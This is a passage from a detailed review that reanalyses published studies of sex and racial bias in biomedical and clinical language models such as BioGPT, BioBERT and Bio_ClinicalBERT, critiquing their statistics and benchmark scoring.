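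Every term had to be in GloVe's dictionary, which removed many of the rarer diseases and left some lists very short. For a term made of several pieces, Gray and Wu averaged the embeddings of the pieces.

In the table, an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05, and the number in brackets is the number of terms on each side.

| Test | GloVe | BERT | LegalBERT | BioBERT | GPT-2 | BioGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
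| Almost exclusive to one sex (6) | 0.900* | 0.537 | 0.400* | 0.727* | 0.449* | 0.912* |
| At least three times as common in one sex (11) | 0.833* | 0.555* | 0.200 | 0.608* | 0.248 | 0.596* |
| About equally common in both sexes (5) | 0.553 | 0.938 | 0.749 | 0.558 | 0.588 | 0.447* |
| Side effects of drugs (10) | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.675 | 0.603 | 0.477* | 0.341 |
| Finnish and Ashkenazi Jewish diseases (5) | 0.659 | 0.343 | 0.348* | 0.844* | 0.626 | 0.647 |
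| Black, Hispanic and white people (4) | 0.556 | 0.637 | 0.663* | 0.868* | 0.421 | 0.823 |
| Control (6) | 0.563 | 0.700* | 0.302 | 0.652 | 0.394 | 0.466 |

BioGPT and BioBERT both had significant scores on the two tests of conditions that mainly affect one sex. On the sex-neutral conditions, BioGPT's score of 0.447 was significant (p = 0.012), but BioBERT's 0.558 was not (p = 0.956). BioBERT had significant scores on both ethnicity tests, and BioGPT had none.

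### Knowledge of sex differences

The clearest results are for conditions that mainly affect one sex, and they most likely reflect medical knowledge. GloVe, which was trained on general web text, scored almost as high as BioGPT, so this knowledge does not require biomedical training. Some of it may concern anatomy rather than disease, since "ovarian cancer" and "testicular cancer" share the word "cancer" and much of the difference between them could come from the names of the organs.

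The score alone does not show whether a model associates conditions with the correct sex. Gray and Wu checked this for BioBERT by adding sixteen words for objects, such as "rock", "cloud" and "bicycle", to the pool and running 500 tests. "Woman", "she" and "her" had the strongest links to the women's conditions. The sex-neutral conditions showed no such pattern, and the word that stood out was "book". Gray and Wu do not present this analysis for BioGPT. It would be surprising if BioGPT had the sexes reversed, but the published score does not rule this out.

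BioGPT's result on sex-neutral conditions is potentially more worrying, because a model should not connect meningitis or cellulitis with either sex. But 0.447 is a small effect size. With n conditions on each side, a random division typically gives an effect size of about 2 / √(2n − 1), which is 2 for n = 1, as Ethayarajh and colleagues proved, and 0.67 for n = 5. So gender words separated these two lists less than they would typically separate random lists, and the result was significant only because random dictionary words separated them even less.

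BERT scored 0.938 on the same test, but this was not significant (p = 0.113) because the gender words did not stand out from random words, which also produced a large spread for these conditions. Scores from different models therefore cannot be ranked by size. BioGPT's 0.912 on sex-specific conditions does not mean that it has stronger gender associations than BioBERT, which scored 0.727.

The number of tests is another reason for caution. Gray and Wu ran 42 combinations of model and test, so about two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if there were no real associations. They dismiss GPT-2's result on side effects (p = 0.042) as probably noise. BioGPT's result is stronger (p = 0.012), but the simplest correction for running seven tests on one model lowers the cut-off to about 0.007. Only BioGPT's two results for conditions that mainly affect one sex would pass.

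Even if the association is real, it is hard to say what it consists of. One list includes conditions such as Hodgkin lymphoma and meningitis, and the other includes cellulitis and haemorrhoids. A significant score means that gender words distinguish the lists somewhat, but it does not identify which condition is more associated with which sex. This evidence does not justify saying that BioGPT has a harmful gender bias about ordinary illnesses.

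### Race and ethnicity

BioBERT's scores on ethnicity were 0.844 for the hereditary diseases (p = 0.004) and 0.868 for the test of three racial groups (p < 0.001). Gray and Wu take these as signs that BioBERT has learned real differences in who gets which disease. That is plausible for the hereditary diseases, since papers about them often name the population.

LegalBERT's results weaken this reading. They were also significant on both tests, although the contracts and court cases in its training data presumably contain little about Tay-Sachs disease or hypertriglyceridaemia. Gray and Wu suggest that LegalBERT may be sensitive to ethnic terms in general. If so, the same sensitivity could explain part of BioBERT's result.

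The racial test has only four conditions on each side. For lists that short, a random division typically gives an effect size of about 0.76, not far below BioBERT's 0.868. The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of attribute words but not in the choice of conditions, so four different conditions might have given another result. The words "white" and "black" are also ambiguous because they are colours as well as racial terms, and one of the conditions is vitiligo, which turns patches of skin white.

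The test doesn't show which group is responsible for the score either. Gray and Wu say that comparing the groups in pairs could help, but they did this only for the control test, using GloVe and the three BERT models. None of the pairwise results was significant. The largest was an effect size of 0.822 for BERT, comparing Black and Hispanic words (p = 0.084). Yet BERT had a significant SD-WEAT result on the same control test, where there should have been no association. Gray and Wu suggest that BERT may not capture what the terms mean, but the method may also sometimes give false positives.

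BioGPT scored 0.823 on the racial test, close to BioBERT's score. The result was not significant (p = 0.190) because random words produced a wide spread of scores in BioGPT as well. The test could not separate any effect of race from that background, so it does not show that BioGPT is free of racial associations.

### Single words and missing models

All these tests used words in isolation, but "diabetes" may have different associations in a sentence about pregnancy than in one about an elderly man. Gray and colleagues (2024) note that an earlier version of WEAT, which puts the words into simple sentences, usually found less bias than tests of single words. Gray and Wu leave for future work how context affects the associations and whether the associations affect a model's performance on a task.

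They also left out Bio_ClinicalBERT. They mention ClinicalBERT as relevant but say they aimed to demonstrate a method, not to survey every model. Bio_ClinicalBERT probably began with BioBERT's associations, but its training on hospital notes may have strengthened, weakened or replaced them.

### Other evidence on BioGPT

One other study has tested BioGPT for bias, though not about medicine. Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025), in *AfriStereo*, collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria. They turned each into a pair of sentences, such as "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring", and compared the probabilities that eleven models gave to the two versions:

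bias score = log P(stereotype) − log P(opposite)

A model with no preference should favour the stereotype in about half the pairs. BioGPT Large, a version with 1.5 billion weights, favoured it in 55%, a result just short of statistical significance (p = 0.0585). Nine general models favoured it in 63% to 78%, and FinBERT, a model for financial text, favoured it in 50%.

Le Beux and colleagues suggest that specialised training text may contain fewer stereotypes, which is reasonable because research abstracts rarely generalise about whether Igbo people are business-minded or old people are wise. But the comparison is flawed because some of the opposites just add "not", as in "Maasai are not warriors", and a longer sentence usually has a lower probability whatever it is about. This could push any model's result towards the stereotype. The low figure for BioGPT is mildly reassuring about social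 stereotypes, but it doesn't measure whether the model links race or sex to illness, pain or treatment.

Both studies examine BioGPT's word vectors, not the text it writes, although Microsoft built it partly to generate text. Journalists at Futurism tested its writing in March 2023 and found that it often gave false medical answers. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital ghosts?*, it wrote that the "average number of ghosts per hospital was 1.4" and falsely attributed to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention the statement that vaccines may cause autism. A senior Microsoft researcher replied that BioGPT is a research project. These answers are a good reason not to rely on the model for medical advice, but the reports do not compare its answers about different groups of patients.

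No published study appears to have tested whether BioGPT writes differently about patients from different demographic groups, for example by describing pain differently in Black and white patients or suggesting different treatments for men and women with the same symptoms.

*Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* reports this kind of test on seven other, general models. Each model wrote made-up patient records for 20 diseases, and the study compared the share of men and women in the records with the real share for each disease. For four of the models, two versions each of Llama 2 and Qwen, the shares differed significantly for 18 of the 20 diseases. The exceptions were preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. A similar test could have BioGPT complete an opening such as "The patient with lupus was a" many times and count how often the next words describe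 a man or a woman.

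## Fill-in-the-blank tests of clinical BERT models

BERT and its variants learn by filling in blanks, so the most direct way to test them is to give them a sentence with a blank and look at the probabilities they assign to possible words. The tester can name an illness and hide the word for the patient, or name the patient and hide the illness. Either way, each word appears in a sentence, unlike in Gray and Wu's tests of BioBERT and BioGPT.

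Raw probabilities can mislead, however. Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, gave Bio_ClinicalBERT a few sentences in the style of hospital notes. One concerned a "32yr old ____ pt" (patient) admitted after an overdose of tricyclic antidepressants, and the model gave male words a probability of 0.70. They took this to mean that the model links drug problems with men. But in a sentence about a "33yr old ____ pt" who had come out as very introverted on a personality test, the probability was 0.69. The model is unlikely to link overdoses and introversion with men almost equally. More probably, it gives male words a high probability after an opening like "32yr old", whatever comes next.

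### Allowing for the starting point

Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction for this. They worked with plain BERT and sentences such as "he is a programmer", but the method carries over directly to illness. The tester first hides only the word for the patient and records the probability of "man". The tester then hides the illness as well and records the probability of "man" again. This second figure is called the prior, and it measures how readily the model puts "man" in that position when it knows nothing about the illness. The log probability bias score is

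score(man) = log [ P(man | sentence with the illness shown) / P(man | same sentence with the illness hidden) ]

Take the sentence "this is a 45-year-old ____ with diabetes" and these invented probabilities:

| | Illness shown | Illness hidden | Shown / hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.25 | 0.22 |
| "woman" | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.625 | −0.47 |

With the illness shown, "man" is three times as probable as "woman", which looks like a strong association between diabetes and men. But "man" was already 1.5 times as probable before the model saw the word "diabetes". The illness only doubled the ratio. The two scores give the same answer, since they are 0.69 apart and e^0.69 is 2. (Kurita and colleagues reserve the name "log probability bias score" for this gap between the two scores, but the clinical studies use it for each word's own score.)

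The doubling also has a natural interpretation. By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities were consistent with one another, then

P(man | diabetes) / P(man) = P(diabetes | man) / P(diabetes)

and the same would hold for "woman". Dividing one equation by the other shows that a ratio of 2 would mean the model treats diabetes as twice as common in men as in women. BERT learns to fill each blank separately and nothing forces its answers to be consistent, so this is only an approximation. It is still useful, because one can compare the model's ratio with the real one in the hospital's records.

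Kurita and colleagues tested the score on five associations that people show in psychological tests, such as men with careers and women with family. They found all five in BERT at p < 0.01 using the score, but none using the Word Embedding Association Test. The comparison was not entirely fair, because for their own method they replaced many of the test words with a few common ones, such as "he" and "she".

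Their results also suggest that the correction is incomplete. BERT associated 88.5% of the job titles of 1,000 highly paid employees of a Maryland county more strongly with men than with women, but it also favoured men for 80.0% of a list of positive character traits and 78.9% of a list of negative ones. This probably reflects a general preference for "he" that dividing by the prior didn't remove, rather than just a stereotype about well-paid work. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) adds that words for advantaged groups are more common in text, which makes several of the older blank-filling measures less reliable. With measures designed to avoid this problem, it still found bias in masked models, but less than Kurita and colleagues had reported.

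### Eight topics in hospital shorthand

Zhang and colleagues applied the score to SciBERT and to the clinical BERT they built from it, so differences between the two models should mostly come from the hospital notes.

The researchers chose eight topics on which earlier research had found unequal treatment or reasons to expect it: heart disease, diabetes, hypertension, addiction, mental illness, painkillers, HIV and "do not resuscitate" orders. For each topic they produced between 256 and 18,000 sentences in the shorthand of real clinical notes. Two examples are "This is a 50 yo ____ with a hx of heroin addiction", where "hx" means history, and "____ pt is dnr".

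The researchers compared male and female words within a topic using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between the male and female scores for each sentence, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same sex.

The table converts their average scores into ratios, assuming natural logarithms. A ratio of 2 means that naming the condition doubles the probability of male words relative to female words, and a ratio below 1 means that it shifts the probability towards female words. Asterisks mark differences that Zhang and colleagues found significant at p < 0.01. The last column gives the equivalent ratio in the hospital's discharge notes, calculated from the sex of the patients whose notes mention the topic. This ratio is adjusted for the share of men among all adult patients, which Johnson and colleagues report as 55.9%.

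| Topic | Sentences | SciBERT ratio | Clinical BERT scores (male, female) | Clinical BERT ratio | Ratio in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 3,600 | 0.83 | 0.616, −1.247 | 6.44* | 1.44 |
| Diabetes | 3,600 | 0.86 | 0.205, −0.865 | 2.92* | 1.02 |
| Hypertension | 10,800 | 0.98 | 0.440, −0.402 | 2.32* | 1.00 |
| "Do not resuscitate" | 256 | 1.04 | −0.636, −1.357 | 2.06* | 0.85 |
| Heart disease | 18,000 | 0.88* | 0.264, −0.352 | 1.85* | 1.12 |
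| Addiction | 2,048 | 0.89 | 0.021, −0.515 | 1.71* | 1.06 |
| Mental illness | 9,000 | 0.78* | 0.084, −0.263 | 1.41* | 0.74 |
| Painkillers | 480 | 0.44 | −0.077, 0.105 | 0.83 | 1.04 |

SciBERT showed significant differences on two topics, both in favour of female words. After training on the notes, it showed significant differences on seven topics, all in favour of male words.

The number of significant topics is a poor guide to how much changed, because significance depends heavily on the number of sentences. SciBERT's ratio for painkillers was 0.44, which means it favoured female words by a factor of 2.3, but with 480 sentences this was not significant. Its ratio for heart disease was 0.88, a negligible difference, but with 18,000 sentences this was significant. The samples suggest that many of the sentences differ only in the patient's age or the abbreviation for the illness, and a test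 that treats near-copies as separate evidence will give p-values that are too low.

The sizes of the ratios are better evidence. Excluding painkillers, SciBERT's ratios ranged from 0.78 to 1.04 and the clinical model's from 1.41 to 6.44, so training on the notes clearly changed the ratios. The published scores come from a single clinical model, so they don't show whether a second training run on the same notes would give the same figures.

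### Do the notes explain the lean towards men?

Zhang and colleagues describe the shift as a move towards the majority sex in the notes. But the prior should already account for the larger number of men, so this explanation works only for conditions in which men are over-represented. They are barely over-represented for most of these topics and not at all for hypertension, yet the model's ratio for hypertension was 2.3.

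Billing codes show a similar pattern for hypertension. In the records Zhang and colleagues used for prediction, 42.4% of women and 40.0% of men had a code for the ordinary form of the disease. (Their table prints these figures under the opposite headings, but the weighted average matches the stated overall rate of 41.07% only if the higher figure belongs to women.) With the same correction, 38.0% of men and 25.8% of women had codes for coronary and related heart disease, a ratio of 1.47. That is fairly close to the model's 1.85 and well above the 1.12 found by counting mentions. A word search picks up notes that mention heart disease for any reason, including to rule it out, so the last column of the table is only a rough benchmark.

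The model favoured male words on two topics where female patients are over-represented, mental illness and "do not resuscitate" (DNR) orders. Women make up 51.6% of the patients whose notes mention mental illness, although they are a minority in the hospital. For DNR orders, the male and female scores were both negative, which means that the words "is dnr" made male and female words less likely and some other word more likely. Male words fell to about 53% of their prior probability and female words to about 26%.

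One possible explanation is that the clinical model generally favours men and the correction did not remove this bias, as seems to have happened with BERT and character traits. Zhang and colleagues did not include a control topic, such as a sore throat or a broken wrist, which would have helped test this. If the model also favoured male words in sentences about such a topic, a ratio of 2 for hypertension would be weak evidence that it links hypertension in particular with men.

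The eight topics can serve as a crude control for each other. Their median ratio is about 2. Dividing each ratio by the median gives about 0.7 for mental illness, almost exactly the ratio in the notes, and about 1.2 for hypertension. HIV remains at 3.3, more than twice the ratio in the notes. This adjustment is speculative, but it suggests that HIV is the best candidate for a topic-specific association that the model exaggerates. The association also appears to come from the notes, since SciBERT slightly favoured female words for HIV.

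The procedure that Zhang and colleagues print has a small problem for anyone repeating the experiment. It inserts the illness into the sentence before measuring the prior, which would defeat the purpose of the correction. This is probably an error in the write-up, since they say they followed Kurita and colleagues.

### "Sent to prison"

The most striking example in the same paper is the sentence about a violent patient, which SciBERT completed with "hospital" for white patients and "prison" for Black ones. It is only an illustration. This version of SciBERT had not been trained on hospital notes, so the example does not show the effect of such training. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many other sentences they tried, and they report the words the model produced without their probabilities. If "hospital" had a probability of 0.11 and "prison" 0.10 for a white patient, a tiny shift would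 swap them.

The result held for both words used for white patients and all three used for Black patients, so it probably doesn't depend on one particular word. It shows that the model can produce a racist completion. Estimating how often it does so would require testing many sentences and recording the probabilities for each.

### Hiding the diagnosis instead

Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023), in *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, tested Bio_ClinicalBERT, BERT, BioBERT and Clinical-Longformer. Their prompts described the patient and left the illness blank, as in "A woman is diagnosed with ____". Predicting the illness from the patient matters more for diagnosis than the reverse.

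Bio_ClinicalBERT's top answer was pneumonia for young and old people, for women and men, and for every racial group tested except Asian patients, for whom anxiety came first and pneumonia second. HIV came second for both women and men. It was among the top three answers for Black, Asian and Native Hawaiian patients, but not for white or American Indian patients.

Kim and colleagues scored the overlap between the lists of diagnoses for different groups, from 0 for no shared diagnoses to 1 for identical lists:

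| Model | Young and old | Women and men | Racial groups (average of pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| BioBERT | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

They conclude that the biomedical models are less biased than BERT on gender and more biased on race and age, but the differences are small. Two lists of seven diagnoses that share six would score 0.86, and two that share five would score 0.71, so the gap between Bio_ClinicalBERT and BERT on gender could be due to a single word. Their broader point, that the predicted illness depended more on the choice of model than on the choice of patient, is better supported. For example, BioBERT's top prediction was malaria for nearly everyone.

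These results do not contradict the large ratio for HIV in Zhang's clinical BERT. An overlap score measures only whether a diagnosis is on both lists, so HIV could be several times as probable for men as for women and still rank second for both.

Kim and colleagues also hid the word for the patient in sentences about coronary artery disease, and female words were more probable than male ones. They did not correct the probabilities for the prior, so the result may have the same problem as the overdose sentence. A second method, which scores the rest of the sentence instead of the hidden word, favoured men.

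Sogancioglu and colleagues tested Bio_ClinicalBERT's embeddings, which Gray and Wu did not. They put each illness into a neutral sentence and measured how far the illness's embedding leaned towards the male or female end of a "gender direction" computed from pairs such as "he" and "she". They call a lean accurate if it matches the medical literature and conflicting if it does not. Schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder leaned towards women, although men and women have them at about the same rate. Depression leaned towards men, although women are more likely to have it.

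Every lean the paper lists for Bio_ClinicalBERT was 0.11 or less on a scale that runs to 1, and the paper's discussion contradicts its table by placing depression closer to women. These figures support few firm conclusions. They do show that a result for one clinical BERT may not hold for another, or for another kind of test, because Zhang's clinical BERT favoured men in sentences about mental illness, including some about schizophrenia.

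### Race and the language of behaviour

These studies deal mainly with illness, but clinical notes also describe how patients behave. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested whether Bio_ClinicalBERT predicts words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested" differently depending on the patient's race and sex.

Soetan took 98 sentences from MIMIC-III, such as "The patient requested not to unwrap", and inserted a description of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and male or female. That makes eight versions of each sentence. Soetan then hid the word of interest and compared its probability with the version about a white man:

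score = log P(word | sentence, group) − log P(word | sentence, white man)

This comparison needs no correction for how common the word is, because the same word appears on both sides and its general frequency cancels out. For a set of words about patients' decisions, such as "agreed" and "declined", Soetan compared the probabilities instead of their logarithms.

Seventeen differences from white men had p-values of 0.05 or below:

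| Word | Less probable for | More probable for |
|---|---|---|
| agitated | Black men, Black women | Hispanic men, Asian men |
| confused | Hispanic men, Hispanic women | |
| refused | Black women, Hispanic men, white women | |
| requested | Black men, Black women | Asian women |
| agreed | Black men, Black women | |
| declined | Black men, Black women | |
| presented | | Black women |

Soetan's main interpretation is that the model denies Black patients agency. It was less likely to predict that they requested, agreed to or declined something, and more likely to predict that a Black woman "presented", the medical term for arriving with symptoms. However, it was also less likely to call Black patients agitated or to predict that a Black woman refused something, whereas one would expect the opposite if it had learned the stereotype of the difficult Black patient.

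Thirteen of the 17 differences are decreases, and the rarity of the inserted descriptions could explain some of them. The sentences come from notes that the model trained on, where they presumably read "the patient requested" with no mention of race. Inserting an unusual description could make the original word harder for the model to recover, and a description rarer in the notes than "white male" could make it harder still. Soetan acknowledges that the inserted descriptions may be rare in the training data. Comparing how much each description changes the model's predictions for unrelated words in the same sentences would help test this explanation.

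### How many tests, and how many sentences?

With so many combinations of words and groups, some differences will look significant by chance. Soetan reports that all 17 survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a standard safeguard against this. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets this condition:

p-value in position k ≤ (k / number of tests) × 0.05

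That result and all those before it count as significant. The largest of Soetan's 17 p-values is 0.050. It passes in position 17 only if 17 divided by the number of tests is at least 1, so there can have been at most 17 tests.

Soetan also mentions two results that were not significant, "presented" for Black men (p = 0.340) and "requested" for white women (p = 0.052), so there were at least 19 tests. After correcting for 19 tests, only eight of the 17 significant results would remain significant. There could have been as many as 119 tests, since Soetan's three word lists have 17 entries and each could be compared between white men and seven other groups. The real number is probably lower because some words had too few sentences to test. Even after correcting for 119 tests, "requested" for Black men and Black women and "agreed" for Black women would remain significant. These three results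 are the study's best evidence of a racial difference in Bio_ClinicalBERT.

The results also rest on fewer sentences than the total of 98 suggests. A test's t statistic and p-value together show roughly how many pairs it used. For "confused" and Hispanic men, t = 3.207 and p = 0.033, which implies five sentences. "Agitated" had about nine and "presented" about 20. Soetan seems to have tested each word only in its own sentences, which is sensible but makes it hard to rule out the effect of one or two unusual sentences.

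### Does the model amplify the notes?

Soetan's main conclusion is that the model mostly generates its bias itself rather than inheriting it from its training data, so more balanced data would probably not be enough to remove it. Soetan compared the model's predictions with how often each word occurs in the notes of each racial group, and reports that 21 of 32 significant findings (65.6%), including 12 of 15 for Black patients, go in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. "Refused", for example, has a rate of 15.38 in the notes of Black patients and 7.75 in those of white patients, but the model predicted it less often for Black women.

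Soetan's total of 32 "significant findings" doesn't match the 17 significant results. The total consists of 15 findings for Black patients, eight for Hispanic patients and nine for Asian patients, which suggests an explanation. Comparing eight words across three races would give eight findings for each race. Adding the eight significant results for words about decisions, seven for Black patients and one for Asian women, gives exactly 15, eight and nine. If this explanation is right, 24 of the 32 findings are all the comparisons for eight words, whether significant or not. Soetan prints 12 of the 24, including comparisons for "cooperative", "compliance" and "refusing", three words with no significant result anywhere in the paper.

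Using only the 17 significant results would not weaken the headline figure. One of them, "refused" for white women, can't be compared with the notes because Soetan gives word rates by race alone. Of the other 16, 13 (81%) contradict the notes. The problem with the figure is the word rates used for the comparison.

The rates in the table look like percentages of notes, although Soetan describes them as occurrences per 10,000 words. Every rate for Hispanic patients is a whole multiple of 100/24, or 4.17 (the table contains 0, 4.17, 8.33, 12.50, 37.50 and 41.67), and every rate for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 100/21, or 4.76. Rates calculated from millions of words would not fall into this pattern, but percentages of 24 and 21 notes would. The rates for the other groups are consistent with percentages of 130 notes for Black patients and 890 for white patients.

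This is an inference from the arithmetic, not something that Soetan states. For comparison, Markowitz (2022), in *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine*, counted the MIMIC-III notes by group:

| Group | Notes in MIMIC-III | Notes that would fit Soetan's rates |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,295,941 | 890 |
| Black | 180,410 | 130 |
| Hispanic | 65,218 | 24 |
| Asian | 55,249 | 21 |

If the inference is correct, many of the contradictions depend on too few notes to be meaningful. "Agitated" would appear in one of the 24 Hispanic notes, or 4.17%, against 4.38% of the white ones. One more Hispanic note containing the word would make the Hispanic rate the higher of the two. The word would appear in none of the 21 Asian notes, but there would be about a 39% chance of this even if the true rate were the same as for white patients. Seven of the 13 contradictions would disappear if one note in the relevant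 group were different. The comparison for "refused" is much more reliable, with 20 of 130 Black notes against 69 of 890 white ones.

The paper's main table and appendix give different word rates. In the main table, "compliance" is more common in Black patients' notes than in white patients' notes (7.69 against 5.17). In the appendix it is less common (6.43 against 8.21), and using those rates would reverse the comparison with the model.

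Even with accurate rates, the comparison would be unfair, because Soetan grouped the notes by the race recorded in the hospital's database, which the model was not trained on. The model could learn that "refused" goes with Black patients only from notes that mention the patient's race, and van Aken and colleagues found that notes seldom do. A better benchmark would count words only in the notes that state the patient's race. Soetan also acknowledges that the rates cover all uses of a word, not only those in similar contexts. Associations missing from the notes could also come from the model's earlier training on general text and research papers.

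Detecting amplification requires comparing the sizes of associations in the notes and the model, as well as their directions. If notes use "refused" more often about Black patients and the model predicts it less often for them, the model has reversed the association, which may be a problem in its own right but is not amplification. A model that tripled a small difference in the notes would count in Soetan's analysis as merely reflecting them, because the direction would be the same. When size is also considered, the evidence for amplification is better in Zhang's clinical BERT, where the ratio for HIV was 6.4 against 1.4 in the notes, than in anything Soetan reports about Bio_ClinicalBERT.

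## Stereotype benchmarks, and why tests of the same model disagree

Results are hard to compare when researchers each write their own test sentences. A benchmark fixes the test items and the scoring, so anyone can run a new model and get a comparable score. The two best-known stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, cover everyday American stereotypes and have little to do with medicine, but researchers have run clinical models on StereoSet and adapted both to illness. The results conflict, and one study's conclusion seems to rest on reading the scale backwards.

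### StereoSet's three scores

Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had US crowdworkers write 16,995 test items about gender, professions, race and religion. Half are sentences with a blank and three possible fillings. In "Girls tend to be more ____ than boys", the stereotype is "soft", the anti-stereotype is "determined" and the unrelated word is "fish". The other half give a sentence about a member of a group and three sentences that might follow it. A model gets three scores:

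language modelling score = % of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one

stereotype score = % of items in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype

icat = language modelling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

The ideal language modelling score is 100. The ideal stereotype score is 50, because an unbiased model should prefer the stereotype half the time. The icat score combines the two and is ideally 100. On the fill-in-the-blank items in the public part of the data, BERT scored 83.02 for language modelling and 58.68 for stereotypes, so its icat score was 83.02 × (100 − 58.68) / 50 = 68.61.

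A fair model would have a stereotype score of 50, but so would a model so poor at language that it chose at random. Nadeem and colleagues also found that models with better language modelling scores tended to have higher stereotype scores. A model whose stereotype score falls after medical training may therefore have become fairer, or just worse at everyday English.

### CrowS-Pairs and whole sentences

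CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "women" and "men" in a sentence about not knowing how to drive. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*, designed its scoring to avoid a problem with word frequency. If a model finds "John" more probable than "Shaniqua" in some sentence, the reason may simply be that "John" is a more common name. So the tester leaves the name visible, hides each of the other words in turn and adds up the logarithms of their probabilities:

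score(sentence) = Σ log P(shared word | all the other words in the sentence)

This sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood. It is always negative, and a score closer to zero means the model rates the shared words as more likely with that name or group. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotyped sentence scores higher, and the ideal is again 50. BERT scored 60.5. Nangia and colleagues knew of no reliable way to calculate the score for autoregressive models, so the test can't be used directly on BioGPT.

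The two benchmarks also test different things, because StereoSet changes the description of a group and CrowS-Pairs changes which group is described. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) give the example of a mother who is either "caring" or "mean". A model that prefers "caring" has not necessarily learned the harmful stereotype that mothers are more caring than fathers. To test for that stereotype, one has to keep the description and change the parent.

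### A scale read backwards

In *Assessing gender bias in medical and scientific masked language models with StereoSet*, Robinson (2021) ran the benchmark on four medical or scientific models and two general ones, BERT and RoBERTa, which is similar to BERT but trained on more text. On a scale that Robinson describes as running from 0 (high bias) to 100 (little or none), BERT scored 57.26 and RoBERTa 61.97, while the medical models Bio_ClinicalBERT and CORe scored 55.46 and 50.47. Robinson concluded that the medical models were more biased, and suggested that hospital notes may contain more stereotypes than Wikipedia.

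Robinson's description of the scale fits the icat score, but the numbers do not. The table compares Robinson's results for BERT with the three scores that Nadeem and colleagues published for it on the public fill-in-the-blank items:

| | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson's score | 63.14 | 60.00 | 53.33 | 58.23 | 57.26 |
| Stereotype score | 61.48 | 60.85 | 56.30 | 56.28 | 58.68 |
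| icat | 63.56 | 64.45 | 73.27 | 71.85 | 68.61 |
| Language modelling score | 82.50 | 82.31 | 83.82 | 82.16 | 83.02 |

Robinson's figures are all within three points of the stereotype scores. For race, they are 20 points from the icat score. The comparison is less clear for RoBERTa, because Robinson's 61.97 is closer to the published icat score of 63.74 than to the stereotype score of 55.21.

The arithmetic settles the matter. According to Nangia and colleagues, the public fill-in-the-blank part of StereoSet has 2,106 items. All six of Robinson's overall scores are whole-number shares of 2,106. BERT's 57.26%, for example, is 1,206 items. The category scores likewise fit 255 items on gender, 810 on professions, 962 on race and 79 on religion, which add up to 2,106. The counts add up within each model too. For Bio_ClinicalBERT they are 139, 469, 519 and 41, a total of 1,168, which is exactly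 its overall score of 55.46%. An icat score is a product of two percentages and would not behave like this. A language modelling score might, but BERT's would then be about 83. Robinson's numbers are therefore almost certainly stereotype scores, calculated as simple shares of the items. (The small differences from the published figures for BERT may arise because Nadeem and colleagues averaged over the groups tested instead of over the items.)

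With an ideal of 50, the order of the models reverses:

| Model | Robinson's score | Items with stereotype preferred | Distance from 50 | Gender score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 61.97 | 1,305 | 11.97 | 73.33 |
| BERT | 57.26 | 1,206 | 7.26 | 63.14 |
| SciBERT | 56.22 | 1,184 | 6.22 | 58.04 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT | 55.46 | 1,168 | 5.46 | 54.51 |
| Discharge-summary version | 54.80 | 1,154 | 4.80 | 54.12 |
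| CORe | 50.47 | 1,063 | 0.47 | 54.51 |

The medical and scientific models preferred stereotypes less often than the general models did. Robinson describes gender as the general models' best category, but it is the one in which they showed the most stereotyping. The scores do not support the idea that hospital notes contain more stereotypes than Wikipedia.

These scores don't show that the medical models are fairer. Bio_ClinicalBERT and BERT differ by only 38 items, and with 2,106 items each score has a margin of error of about two points either way. CORe's score is what one would expect from choosing at random. It was last trained to match passages instead of filling in blanks, so it may have partly lost the skill the test relies on. The language modelling scores would help show whether that happened, but Robinson does not report them.

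### Two answers about heart disease

The overlap scores that Kim and colleagues calculated come from ten prompts, such as "____ suffers from ____". They added up each diagnosis's scores across the prompts to make a list for each group. If two lists share n diagnoses, then

overlap = 2n / (length of first list + length of second list)

The overlap varied between pairs of racial groups, which the average doesn't show. In Bio_ClinicalBERT, it was 0.6 between white and Black patients but 0.8 between Black and Native Hawaiian patients.

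On gender, Bio_ClinicalBERT's lists overlapped more than BERT's, which agrees with the corrected reading of Robinson's results. On race, Bio_ClinicalBERT's lists overlapped less than BERT's, while Robinson's scores for the two models differ by only six items. But overlap doesn't measure stereotyping, because a model that had learned real differences in who gets which disease would score worse than one that predicted the same disease for everyone.

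Kim and colleagues also ran a case study on coronary artery disease and cardiac catheterisation, a procedure in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart. Earlier research had found that doctors thought women and younger patients less likely to have the disease, and that women and Black patients were less likely to get the procedure. To see whether the models had similar associations, Kim and colleagues used the raw score of the hidden word for the patient and the CrowS-Pairs sentence score. The raw scores below are in millionths.

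| Topic | Group | Raw score | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | Women | 85.8 | −65.07 |
| | Men | 60.8 | −64.08 |
| Coronary artery disease | Young people | 7.29 | −74.70 |
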